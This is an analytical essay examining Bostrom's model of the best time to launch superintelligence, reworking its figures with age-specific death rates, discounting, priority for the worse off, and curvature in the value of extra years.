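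The best wait is short when progress is either very slow or very fast. Slow progress reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during the wait, while fast progress soon makes the risk so small that there is little left to gain. For a starting risk of 50%, waiting becomes worthwhile once progress exceeds about 2.3% a year. The best wait then rises to 9.6 years when progress is around 7.5% a year, before falling to 3.9 years at 50% and less than a year at 99%. Slow and fast progress can lead to similar waits but very different risks at launch. With a starting risk of 99%, the risk at launch is 18.6% if progress is 10% a year and 1% if progress is 90% a year.

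Bostrom concludes that the best delay is typically less than ten years unless the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. It exceeds ten years in only eight of his 49 combinations of starting risk and rate of progress. That count partly reflects the rates he chose, since three of the seven are 50% a year or higher and none lies between 1% and 10%, where many of the long delays occur. At 5% a year, for example, the best delay for a starting risk of 80% is 18 years.

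Häggström objected that Bostrom's calculations sometimes recommend launching immediately even when the risk is 95%. In the table for the basic timing model, that happens only in the row with no safety progress. If research could cut the risk by as little as 0.06% a year, waiting would be better. Häggström's wider complaint still holds, though, because the model does recommend launching at risks that most people would find appalling. In another comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the reader who coded the model gave the example of a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress. The planner waits almost nine years and then launches at a risk of 32%, with an expected 774 years of life. A few more decades of work would have brought the risk close to zero, but most people now alive would be dead by then.

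### Two objections to the cost of waiting

Rerunning the model every year would not postpone the launch forever, even if the people alive always had 40 years left. The level of risk at which to launch stays fixed because it depends only on death rates and the speed of progress, while the actual risk keeps falling towards it. If the risk starts at 50% and progress cuts it by a tenth each year, a planner should wait 9.4 years. After five of those years the risk is 29.5%, and the same formula gives a remaining wait of 4.4 years.

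Another reader questioned whether everyone who dies during the wait is lost. If superintelligence could revive people from preserved brains, the reader argued, it would be absurd to launch at once at a 50% risk with 1% yearly progress, though Bostrom's table gives that as the best choice. Under the formula, the objection holds if enough people choose preservation and it works. If a successful launch would revive half of those who died during the wait, the highest risk at which launching at once is best falls from 69% to 52% at 1% yearly progress, and from 19% to 10% at 10% progress. In the reader's example, waiting becomes better once about 54% of those who died would be revived.

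Bostrom agreed that progress in preservation would be a good way to lengthen the best wait for people now alive. He thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain, but hardly anyone uses them, so preservation has almost no effect on the threshold today.

### Background extinction risk and selfish actors

Damon Binder published a simpler timing model in 2021, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites among its forerunners. Binder's planner cares only about whether humanity survives to achieve its potential, so individual deaths during the wait don't count. Delay is still dangerous in this model because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could destroy humanity before aligned superintelligence is available to protect against it.

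If the yearly background risk of extinction is λ, the best moment to launch comes when the chance of success is growing in proportion by exactly λ a year. If the launch risk falls exponentially, as in Bostrom's model, this gives a threshold of

λ/(λ + r).

This has the same form as Bostrom's ceiling for an unlimited life after launch, but uses the background extinction rate instead of the individual death rate. In Binder's example, background risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, which gives a threshold of about 0.9%. Replacing the 0.1% with Bostrom's 2.5% raises the threshold to 19.2%.

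That difference greatly changes the launch date. With a 20% risk today and 10% yearly progress, Binder's planner would wait 29 years and Bostrom's would wait eight months. At Bostrom's death rate, more than half of the people now alive would die in those 29 years. The average life expectancy of people now alive would be about 690 years, compared with 1,121 with the eight-month wait. Most of the disagreement between the two planners therefore comes from whether they count ordinary deaths as a harm of delay, and they could choose these different dates even if they agreed entirely about how dangerous AI is.

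Binder warned that actors will take larger gambles if they care more about their own survival, or that of their ideals or descendants, than about humanity's. Such actors face a higher yearly chance of losing what they care about. By the same formula, a government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch at a risk of almost 9%, roughly nine times what Binder's planner would accept for humanity. Counting only the deaths of people now alive, as a presentist planner does, has a similar effect on the arithmetic, though such a planner isn't selfish in this sense.

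Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques could sometimes make extinction more likely, if they lowered the risk enough for a selfish actor to launch while it was still too high for humanity as a whole. *Notes on risk compensation* describes the general problem, in which people use a safer system more dangerously, and this may cancel some or all of the improvement or even outweigh it. One possible example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. By making models more reliable, it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones.

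In Bostrom's basic model, a single safety breakthrough can bring the launch forward without lowering the risk the planner accepts. Suppose that the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and that a discovery suddenly halves it to 25%. The planner now launches after 2.8 years instead of 9.4, but the risk at launch is still 18.6%. People gain only because the launch comes sooner. A lasting increase in the speed of safety research, by contrast, lowers the risk at which the planner launches.

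### When someone else may launch first

All of these calculations assume that nobody launches until the planner decides to. Standard real options theory treats an investment as a choice that its owner can postpone while learning more, and it predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) observes that the United States and China are instead speeding up their investment while acknowledging that AI might fail catastrophically. Tan explains this with a game in which each side tries to move first, and the potential damage goes far beyond the money invested and is linked to the speed of development.

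*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* reaches a related result for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and a success by one of them is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

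A rival can also change what a cautious planner should do. Suppose the planner faces a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, but each year there is a 10% chance that a more careless developer launches first at a risk of 40%. Waiting then adds a risk of 10% × (40% − 20%), or two percentage points a year. The yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting roughly doubles, from 1.9 points to 3.9, and the risk below which the planner should launch at once rises from 19% to 28%. The planner should therefore launch at once, though it should have waited if there were no rival. If the rival were just as careful and faced the same risk, waiting would not add this extra risk.

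## How death rates differ by age and who gains from an early launch

In Bostrom's timing model, waiting does a lot of harm because 2.5% of people die in each year before the launch. That is more than three times the current rate of about 0.75%, calculated from 170,000 deaths a day and a world population of 8.30 billion (StatisticsTimes, *Demographics of World*, 2026).

Correcting the death rate lowers the risk worth accepting. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the risk below which launching now is better, (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), falls from about 19% to about 6%. At a 20% risk, a year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.5 percentage points, rather than 1.9.

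### Why 40 years left doesn't mean a 2.5% death rate

Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, since it is based on a life expectancy at birth that matches the 73.3 years that Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026) gives for 2023. But he then converts that average into a constant death rate, which is a problem.

Adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age, which demographers call the Gompertz pattern. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses American death rates from 2023, a man's chance of dying within a year is 0.5% at age 50, 1.1% at 60, 2.3% at 70, 5.6% at 80 and 16% at 90. The world's overall death rate stays low because births keep adding young people, who rarely die. But a presentist model counts only people alive at the time of the decision, so their death rate keeps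 rising as they all grow older.

In the American table, men with 40 years left are about 38 years old and women about 43, and their yearly death rates are 0.3% and 0.2%. Men reach a rate of 2.5% at 71 and women at 75, when they have 13 or 14 years left. Bostrom's average person therefore has as many years left as someone around 40 but the death rate of someone in their seventies. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper takes the viewpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family", which is close to accurate for the death rate.

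A rising death rate can match both the current death toll and an average remaining life of 40 years. Suppose the rate among people now alive starts at 0.75% and grows by about 3.8% of its current level each year. After five years, 4% of them have died, compared with 12% at Bostrom's constant rate of 2.5%. After 20 years, 20% have died, compared with 39%. The rising rate passes 2.5% after about 32 years, and from then on a larger share of the survivors dies in each year of delay than in Bostrom's model. After 80 years, 98% have died, compared with 86% at the constant rate.

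This changes the best launch dates considerably:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today | Best wait at a constant 2.5% | Best wait at a rising death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 8.4 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 14.9 years |
| 1% | 50% | At once | 7.7 years |
| 1% | 80% | 14.3 years | 24.5 years |
| 1% | 99% | 35.5 years | 33.8 years |
| 0.1% | 99% | 58.1 years | 40.5 years |

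With a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, the planner now waits more than eight years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is about 8% instead of 18.6%. The constant rate overstates the loss from short delays and understates the loss from the later years of long ones, so most waits get longer but the longest get shorter. A full projection by age and country would give somewhat different numbers, because no single smooth curve fits the whole world, but any realistic projection would start from a death rate well below 2.5%.

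### What people of different ages should accept

The threshold formula also works for a single person, with their own death rate. A rate of 0.1% gives a threshold of about 0.3%, and a rate of 5% gives about 32%, again with 10% yearly safety progress. The formula shows only whether a small delay would help. Working out how long someone should wait also requires following their death rate as they age. The table gives both results for Americans, using the Social Security Administration's figures. The last column assumes that the risk is 20% today.

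| Person | Chance of dying this year | Years left without a launch | Launch-now threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 25 | 0.06% | 57 | None | 23 years |
| Man of 25 | 0.16% | 52 | 0.8% | 19 years |
| Woman of 60 | 0.7% | 25 | 5.5% | 7 years |
| Man of 60 | 1.1% | 22 | 9.2% | 4 years |
| Woman of 80 | 4.1% | 10 | 28% | At once |
| Man of 80 | 5.6% | 8.5 | 35% | At once |

The young woman has no threshold because she is already less likely to die this year than Bostrom expects people to be after a successful launch. The same is true of American women up to age 27. They will need the treatments eventually, but they lose nothing by waiting a year, so they should wait as long as the risk is falling at all.

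At a 20% risk, only men over about 73 and women over about 77 would do better with an immediate launch than with a slightly later one. At a 5% risk, those ages fall to about 53 for men and 59 for women. These figures are for the United States, and the ages would be lower in countries with higher death rates.

The old also have far more at stake in the timing than the young. If the launch happens today at a 20% risk, everyone can expect 1,120 years of life. Waiting 19 years, the best choice for the 25-year-old man, would raise his life expectancy to about 1,317 years. The same wait would cut the 80-year-old man's to about 50 years, a loss more than five times the young man's gain, because he has only a 3% chance of living to see the launch.

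A planner who adds up years will therefore accept more risk than most people should accept for themselves. The threshold for the whole population is 6%, but half the world's people are younger than about 31, and at that age the threshold is 1.4% for an American man and 0.2% for an American woman. The population's threshold is higher because a minority of old and sick people have very high death rates. People aged 80 or over accounted for 17% of deaths in 1995, and the United Nations expects them to account for more than half by the late 2050s.

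The age of the people in charge could also matter. In a footnote, Bostrom worries that the decision may always rest with people who are neither very old nor very sick, and who would each be better off waiting. By the time their preferred date arrives, they may have been replaced by a new group that also has reasons to delay. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. An American man who is 50 now should want to launch in about eight and a half years. If the person deciding were always a man of 50, the launch would come after 15 years. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about cases where one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing.

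### Illness and poverty

Sick people may have even stronger reasons than the old to want an early launch. Someone with a constant death rate has a threshold of 65% if their life expectancy is five years, and 90% if it is one year. But if the cures took ten years to arrive after launch, the person with a one-year life expectancy would almost certainly die first, and their threshold would drop to about 5%.

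Bostrom expects poor and miserable people to favour an earlier launch too, partly because they have less to lose and more to gain. This argument is strong when the choice is now or never, but it barely affects timing in the model without discounting. Even if life after launch were infinitely better than life today, the population's launch-now threshold would rise only from 6.0% to 6.6%. This is because people who live until the launch still get the good years if it succeeds, even if it is delayed by a year. The argument is stronger if people value earlier years more than later ones.

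Bostrom's other argument is that poor people die sooner. He acknowledges that poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years, but says the gap doesn't close, "let alone reverse". A comparison of continents casts doubt on this. INED's *All countries*, a table of 2026 estimates, gives a life expectancy at birth of 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe. The median age is about 19 in Africa and 43 in Europe. Subtracting median age from life expectancy, as Bostrom does, leaves about 45 years for Africans and 37 for Europeans.

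INED puts current death rates at 7.5 per 1,000 people in Africa and 11.4 in Europe, where 21% of people are 65 or older, compared with 4% in Africa. Counting only survival, the launch-now threshold is about 6% for Africa and 9% for Europe. A poor person is still likely to die sooner than a rich person of the same age, so Bostrom's claim is better supported as a comparison between people of the same age than between whole populations.

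### Extra weight for the worse off

So far, a year of life has counted equally whoever receives it. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this extra weight would probably shorten the best delay, since the worse off have more to gain from a launch and, if they are old or sick, less time to wait for a safer one. He treats it as separate from the idea that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. Similarly, $100 might be as useful to a rich man who needs a taxi and has no cash as to a poor man, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor man.

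Giving some people priority means counting their deaths for more, which changes the average death rate in the timing model and therefore the launch-now threshold. Suppose a tenth of the population is old and dies at 4.5% a year, while the rest are young and die at 0.33%. The average is about 0.75%, which gives a threshold of 6%. If the old count double, the threshold rises to about 9%. If the young count double instead, it falls to about 4%. The old would have to count ten times as much as the young to raise the threshold to the 19% that Bostrom gets from his constant death rate.

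The effect of giving priority to the worse off depends on whether the old or the young count as worse off, and Bostrom considers several ways to decide. If people with fewer years remaining are worse off, the old get more weight and the launch should come sooner. Judging by years lived so far instead gives the young more weight, so the launch should come later unless priority for other badly off groups outweighs this.

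Bostrom rejects the measure based on years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill both at 30. Only one dose of medicine is available, and it would let whoever takes it live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just from having lived fewer years. The example is persuasive, but either patient would die at 30 without the medicine and at 50 with it, so it doesn't show what to do when one person has already lived much longer than the other can expect to.

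He prefers to compare total lifespans. He argues that in rich countries, continued medical progress should give the young longer lives than their elders. He suggests that people around 80 can expect the shortest total lives, so they should get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. For poor countries, where many infants die, he says the result isn't obvious without a detailed analysis.

The American life table doesn't support his claim about 80-year-olds. People who reach 80 have already survived what killed others of their generation. At 2023 death rates, a man of 80 can expect to live to 88.5, a man of 60 to 81.8 and a man of 25 to 77.1. The table leaves out future medical progress, which would help the younger men more. But progress would have to add almost seven years to the 60-year-old's life for him to live as long as the 80-year-old. For women the gap is about five years.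 The people with the shortest expected lives are therefore probably younger than 80, and giving them priority could delay the launch.

Bostrom's case is stronger if a breakthrough in life extension is coming even without superintelligence. The people who will die before it arrives, most of them old or sick, would then be much worse off than those who will live to benefit. Giving priority to the worse-off group would favour an earlier launch. However, the same breakthrough would make waiting safer for everyone who lived to see it. The view that seventy years is a full life would favour the young and a longer delay, but Bostrom rejects it.

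All these measures rank people by how they would fare without a launch. A planner could instead give priority to whoever ends up with the shortest life. If a failed launch killed a child of five and a man of 80, this planner would give extra weight to the child's death. The planner would therefore accept less risk, especially since a successful launch would leave the man with a longer total life than most people have ever had.

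### Care for children and parents

People also care about what happens to their relatives. An old woman might gain from an immediate launch but prefer a later one for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom points out that the young also love their parents and grandparents, so they may accept an earlier launch than would be best for themselves. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He isn't sure which age group friends care about more, because many of an old person's friends have already died and the very young haven't yet met many people.

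The formula supports his view as long as people care about each other equally. Suppose an 80-year-old man and his 25-year-old grandson each value the other's life as much as their own. The highest risk the grandfather would accept falls from 35% to 21%, while the grandson's rises from 0.8% to 21%. But a planner who gave both men equal weight would have chosen 21% even if they didn't care about each other.

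Relatives may not care about each other equally, because many parents and grandparents would give up more for their descendants than they would want in return. If the grandfather values his grandson's life half as much as his own, and the grandson values his grandfather's a quarter as much as his own, the threshold for the pair falls from 21% to 20%. Bostrom finds that giving the old priority as the worse off also favours delay, because their wishes, including those for younger relatives, then count for more. He calls this effect "quite subtle and second-order".

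## How discounting and the value of later years change the result

All the calculations so far value a year of life 700 years from now as much as a year of life now. This makes a successful launch look very valuable, since most of the 1,400 years it would bring are centuries away. Some people care less about distant years, or think that the five-hundredth year of a life adds less than the fiftieth. They have less to gain from a launch, so they should usually accept less risk.

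### Counting later years for less

Pure time preference, written ρ, is the yearly rate at which a later year of life counts for less just because it comes later. At a rate of 3%, a year of life counts for 74% of its full value if it comes ten years from now, 22% in 50 years and 5% in a century.

The discount rate ρ must leave out the chance of dying, because the death rate already covers it. Suppose someone says that a year of life 30 years from now is worth a fifth as much to them as this year. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, they have a 47% chance of living that long, which explains part of the discount. A pure time preference of just under 3% explains the rest. A planner who set ρ to the full 5.4% would count the risk of death twice, and would apply today's risk of dying to people whom a launch had made much safer.

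Discounting at a rate ρ adds ρ to both death rates in the formulas. Life without a launch is worth 1/(m0 + ρ), and life after a successful one is worth 1/(m1 + ρ). At 3%, the 40 years people can expect without a launch are worth 18.2 undiscounted years, and the 1,400 years they can expect after a successful launch are worth 32.6. Life after a successful launch is therefore 35 times as long but worth only 1.8 times as much. Over 95% of its value comes from the first century.

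If the quality of life stays the same, the now-or-never threshold becomes (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ):

| Pure time preference | 1,400 years left, starting at once | 1,400 years left, starting after 20 years | 120 years left, starting at once | 120 years left, starting after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 95% | 67% | 55% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 41% | 42% | 24% |
| 3% | 44% | 21% | 30% | 13% |
| 5% | 32% | 10% | 22% | 6% |

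Without discounting, a 20-year delay in the cures hardly changes the threshold. At a 3% discount rate, the same delay cuts it from 44% to 21%. Discounting makes the exact length of life after launch matter much less, since even an unlimited life would raise the 44% threshold only to 45%.

Discounting also makes the timing of ordinary deaths matter when the choice is to launch AI now or never. Bostrom's constant death rate has too many people dying early, when years count most, so it undervalues life without a launch. If the death rate starts at its actual level of 0.75% and rises as people age, the same 40 years are worth about 21 undiscounted years at a 3% discount rate. The threshold for acceptable extinction risk then falls from 44% to 35%.

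### Which rate to use

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses discount rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%, and calls 3% "standard". Health economists commonly use rates near 3%. An influential American panel recommended 3% in 1996, and NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's National Health Service, has long used 3.5%.

But official rates can include much more than impatience. The UK Treasury's 2022 guidance reaches 3.5% by adding two points for expected growth in incomes, one for the risk of catastrophe and only half a point for pure time preference. Bostrom says such practical factors don't belong in ρ. At a rate of 0.5%, the now-or-never threshold is 81%, nearly twice the 44% he would get from the standard rate.

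Surveys offer little support for discounting at a constant rate either. *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, found that this predicted people's choices about health only slightly better than no discounting. The paper also cites a 1997 experiment in which one common method of valuing health predicted people's rankings best with a discount rate of zero.

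People often discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be around 50% a minute to explain this. A planner with similar preferences might approve a launch ten years away, then postpone it whenever the date arrived.

### How discounting lengthens the wait

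When launch can be delayed, the launch-now threshold is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r). With 10% yearly safety progress, discounting at 3% lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 15.1%. If the cures also take 20 years to arrive, it falls to about 7%.

Bostrom's table for a 3% rate includes these best waits:

| Yearly cut in risk | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | Never | Never | Never |
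| 0.1% | At once | 142 years | 612 years | 825 years |
| 1% | At once | 29.1 years | 75.8 years | 97.0 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Discounting makes the biggest difference when progress is slow. At a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. At 50% yearly progress, it hardly changes the wait, because the risk falls so fast that the launch comes within a few years anyway.

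For people alive today, the longest waits amount to never launching, because even at Bostrom's constant death rate, only about nine of the current 8.3 billion would still be living after 825 years.

Without discounting, waiting more than 20 years or never launching is best in four of the 49 combinations of risk and progress in Bostrom's tables, once the misprinted entry is corrected. That rises to nine at a discount rate of 1.5% and twelve at 3%. All twelve have a starting risk of at least 50% and progress of at most 1% a year. Bostrom's conclusion that discounting "rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high" therefore holds only for someone who thinks such cases unlikely.

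### A better life as well as a longer one

So far, discounting has favoured delay. It can do the opposite if a launch would also make life better. Let k be the quality of life after launch divided by its quality today, or q1/q0. The launch-now threshold is then

[m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/k]/(m0 + ρ + r).

With 10% yearly safety progress, this gives:

| Pure time preference | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good | Unlimited improvement |
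|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 19.1% | 19.2% |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 22.1% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| 3% | 15.1% | 24.7% | 32.4% | 34.3% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 38.8% | 41.6% |

A better quality of life barely changes the threshold without discounting, but with discounting, delay makes the years after launch less valuable. At 3%, doubling the quality of life raises the threshold from 15% to 25%. The effect is larger at the actual death rate of 0.75%, where the threshold rises from under 5% to over 15%.

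Even an unlimited improvement in life after launch can't justify launching at every level of risk. At a 3% discount rate, a year's delay reduces the value of that life by a little over 5%, because some people die and the rest have to wait. If the risk is 50% and a year of safety progress cuts it by a tenth, the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. This is more than the loss from delay, so waiting is better however good life after launch would be. If the risk is 20%, the same progress raises the chance of success only from 80% to 82%, a gain of 2.5%, so launching at once is better if the improvement in life is large enough. The gain equals the loss from delay at a risk of 34.3%, where the threshold stops rising.

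### When impatience favours speed

Discounting favours a later launch because it reduces the value of the distant years that a successful launch would add. It also favours an earlier launch because it makes people less willing to wait for a better life. If life after launch is no better than life today, discounting only favours delay.

The second effect is stronger when k is above a threshold of 1 + (m0 − m1)/r. At 10% yearly safety progress, the threshold is about 1.23, so a 25% improvement in quality of life is enough to make discounting a reason to launch sooner. At 1% progress, the threshold rises to 3.4, because the wait for safer AI is much longer and the planner has to look further ahead.

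In Bostrom's tables, a higher discount rate can shorten or lengthen the best wait when life after launch is twice as good. At a 50% risk and 10% progress, raising the rate from 1.5% to 3% and then 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 6.7 and then 5.7. At an 80% risk and 1% progress, the same increases lengthen it from 21.9 years to 27.1 and then 31.4. Elsewhere in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists people with high discount rates among those who should prefer an earlier launch, but that is true only if they also expect a large enough improvement in their lives.

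### A coin flip for a doubled life

Bostrom asks readers to imagine a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them immediately. Someone who values every year equally should be indifferent, and should accept if heads also brings one extra year. Bostrom thinks few people would accept the original flip, and that many would refuse even with the extra year or $10,000 added.

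One explanation is that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Bostrom represents this with the function

u(x) = x^(1 − a)/(1 − a),

where x is the number of years a person can expect, after adjusting for quality and discounting, and a is the curvature over life-years. If a is zero, every year counts equally. His main value is 0.26, at which doubling the years multiplies their value by 2^0.74, or about 1.67. Someone with that curvature would refuse the coin flip and would accept at most a 40% chance of death for a doubled life.

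Bostrom combines this curvature with a 3% discount rate and a life after launch that is twice as good. The table gives the best wait, with the risk remaining at launch in brackets:

| Yearly cut in risk | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once (20%) | At once (50%) | Never | Never |
| 0.1% | 3 days (20%) | 1.9 years (49.9%) | 123 years (70.8%) | 335 years (70.8%) |
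| 1% | 4 days (20%) | 4.4 years (47.9%) | 31.7 years (58.1%) | 50.1 years (59.9%) |
| 10% | 1.1 years (17.9%) | 8.4 years (20.6%) | 12.5 years (21.4%) | 14.4 years (21.6%) |
| 50% | 2.3 years (4.1%) | 3.6 years (4.2%) | 4.2 years (4.2%) | 4.5 years (4.2%) |

Curvature makes the planner more cautious, but the planner still launches at risks that would alarm most people. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, curvature lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch from 24.7% to 20.6%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the planner waits 4.4 years and then launches with a 47.9% chance of killing everyone.

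The waits of three or four days come from the shape of the function, since safety work achieves almost nothing in that time. The function counts time from the moment of decision and gives the first moments after it extremely high value. The planner therefore waits partly so that people get some more life before the gamble. By Bostrom's formula, this would justify waiting about 1.7 years at a 50% risk even with no safety progress, though his table lists an immediate launch.

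The starting point also makes the planner inconsistent. At a 20% risk and 10% progress, the planner waits 1.1 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 17.9%. If the planner then repeats the calculation, counting from zero again, the best choice is to wait another six months. Each further wait is shorter, falling to about a month once the risk is 15%.

### How quickly extra years lose value

Bostrom bases his curvature range of 0.15 to 0.35 on surveys in which people choose between longer lives in poor health and shorter lives in good health. He cites two studies, including *Towards a better QALY model* (Abellán Perpiñán et al., 2006).

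In their first survey, 977 people in Spain said how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with particular health problems. The researchers used the answers to predict how 300 other people would compare mixtures of good and bad health. Predictions that counted every year equally differed significantly from those people's answers for 34 of the 41 health problems tested. A curvature of 0.35 gave the best match, with significant differences for only nine.

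This is good evidence that people don't value all years equally over a decade or so, but Bostrom has to extrapolate from it to more than a thousand years. The survey questions involved no gambles, so the curvature can't reflect a dislike of risk. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues say that it combines impatience, which makes people value later years less, with the diminishing value of each extra year. Bostrom uses curvature from this literature and then also discounts at 3%, so he may be counting impatience twice.

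Other studies give results outside his range. *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality* reports an online survey in which 5,367 people each made 30 to 40 choices. Their answers imply a curvature of about 0.585. At a 20% risk and 10% progress, that curvature would lengthen the best wait from 1.1 years to about four years and lower the risk at launch to 13%.

In contrast, *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) reports almost no curvature in how people value gains in length of life. The participants avoided risks mainly because they were pessimistic about the odds, and they also gave extra weight to losses. People might therefore refuse Bostrom's coin flip even if they valued every year equally. A planner would then have to decide whether to respect their pessimism or correct for it.

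The choice of curvature can change the now-or-never threshold from almost certain death to no risk at all. The table assumes that life after launch is no better than today's:

| Curvature over life-years (a) | Highest risk of death accepted to double one's remaining life | Threshold without discounting | Threshold at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% | 44% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 95% | 39% |
| 0.26 | 40% | 93% | 35% |
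| 0.35 | 36% | 90% | 32% |
| 0.585 | 25% | 77% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 30% | 6% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Within Bostrom's range, discounting lowers the threshold much more than curvature does. But once the curvature parameter a reaches 1, immediate death has infinitely negative value, and no benefit can justify even a tiny chance of it. People don't behave this way, since they risk death whenever they cross a road to enjoy something on the other side. This is a reason to reject the function at high values of a, but it doesn't show that people's actual caution lies between 0.15 and 0.35.

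The infinite penalty also depends on ignoring the years people have already lived. If the function instead covers the whole life of a person who is now 31, death at 31 is bad but not infinitely bad. Without discounting, the threshold is then 78% at a curvature of 1 and 42% at a curvature of 2. Whether the function counts years from birth or from launch can therefore matter as much as its curvature.

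Bostrom also tries an exponential function, in which the value of extra years levels off instead of growing without limit. When set to match his main case, it gives broadly similar launch dates. The two functions differ more when the potential gain is very large. Without discounting, an unlimited life would justify almost any risk under the power function with a curvature of 0.26, but no risk above about 85% under the exponential function.

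### Whether seventy years is a full life

Some people think that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. Bostrom illustrates this view with a cup that can hold only so much life. The view differs from the "fair innings" view in bioethics, that everyone should get a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but on the cup view, living far beyond about 70 would still add little.

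On the full-cup view, a launch would benefit most people mainly by improving their quality of life. An American man of 30 can already expect to live about 36 or 37 of the 40 years before he turns 70. If only those 40 years count and their quality stays the same, his now-or-never threshold is about 7%, compared with 97% if all years count equally.

A launch would put the young at risk of losing years they would probably have had anyway, while people over 70 would have little to lose. Anyone who gives priority to the worse off would favour the young, because they haven't yet had a full life. Bostrom accepts that on this view the best launch date would be significantly later.

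He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. People may not want many more years in that condition, but a launch might restore their health and let their friends and family live on with them. He asks why life should then stop being valuable at 70. This is a strong reply to people who object to a long life because they expect to be frail. It is weaker against those who think that a life can be complete, or that even a healthy person would eventually run out of worthwhile things to do.

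Bostrom also points out that very old people often want to go on living even in poor health. In *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, which he cites, Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998) asked patients how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated this reluctance, and patients still alive a year later were even more reluctant.

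The study shows that life doesn't lose its value at 80, but its questions covered only a single year, so it can't show how much people would value several more centuries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, Tsevat thought the patients had adapted to their illnesses. He had found a similar reluctance to trade time for health among people with HIV or AIDS, and it persisted as the disease progressed.

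The same findings weaken Bostrom's case for a large improvement in the quality of life. If a patient would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health, a year of excellent health is worth at most 1.09 times a year of their present life. That is well below the doubling Bostrom assumes, and below the factor of 1.23 at which discounting begins to favour an earlier launch. A larger improvement would have to come from something other than health, such as wealth or new kinds of experience.

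Other surveys found older people more willing to trade time for health. In *Trading years for perfect health* (Ayalon and King-Kallimanis, 2010), older Americans on average considered 6.86 years of perfect health as good as ten years in imperfect health. This makes a year of perfect health worth about 1.46 years of imperfect health, enough for discounting to favour speed at 10% progress but not at 1%. Answers varied widely, and women and people who rated their own health as poor were more willing to give up years. *Relationship between age and patients' current health state preferences* (Sherbourne, Keeler and colleagues, 1999) found that, among 17,707 outpatients, older patients valued their current health less than younger ones did, mostly because their health was worse.

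## What income gains and the price of a life add

Bostrom assumes that life after a launch might be two or ten times as good, but doesn't say where the improvement would come from. Higher income is one obvious source. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth, and then for faster growth and longer lives together. The answer depends on how much people value extra income compared with extra years.

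### What a year of life is worth

The value of a statistical life is the money people give up to avoid small risks of death, scaled up to one expected death. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they pay $10 million in total and can expect one fewer death. Researchers find these amounts by asking people, or by looking at what they pay for bike helmets and how much extra they earn for dangerous work, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

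Jones starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year. He puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. The ratio is well above one because people value the last dollar they spend much less than the first.

He then needs to know how quickly extra income loses value. He represents the value of a year lived at consumption c as

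u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the curvature over income and being dead counts as zero. He measures consumption in multiples of today's American average and chooses the constant ū so that a year at that average is worth six.

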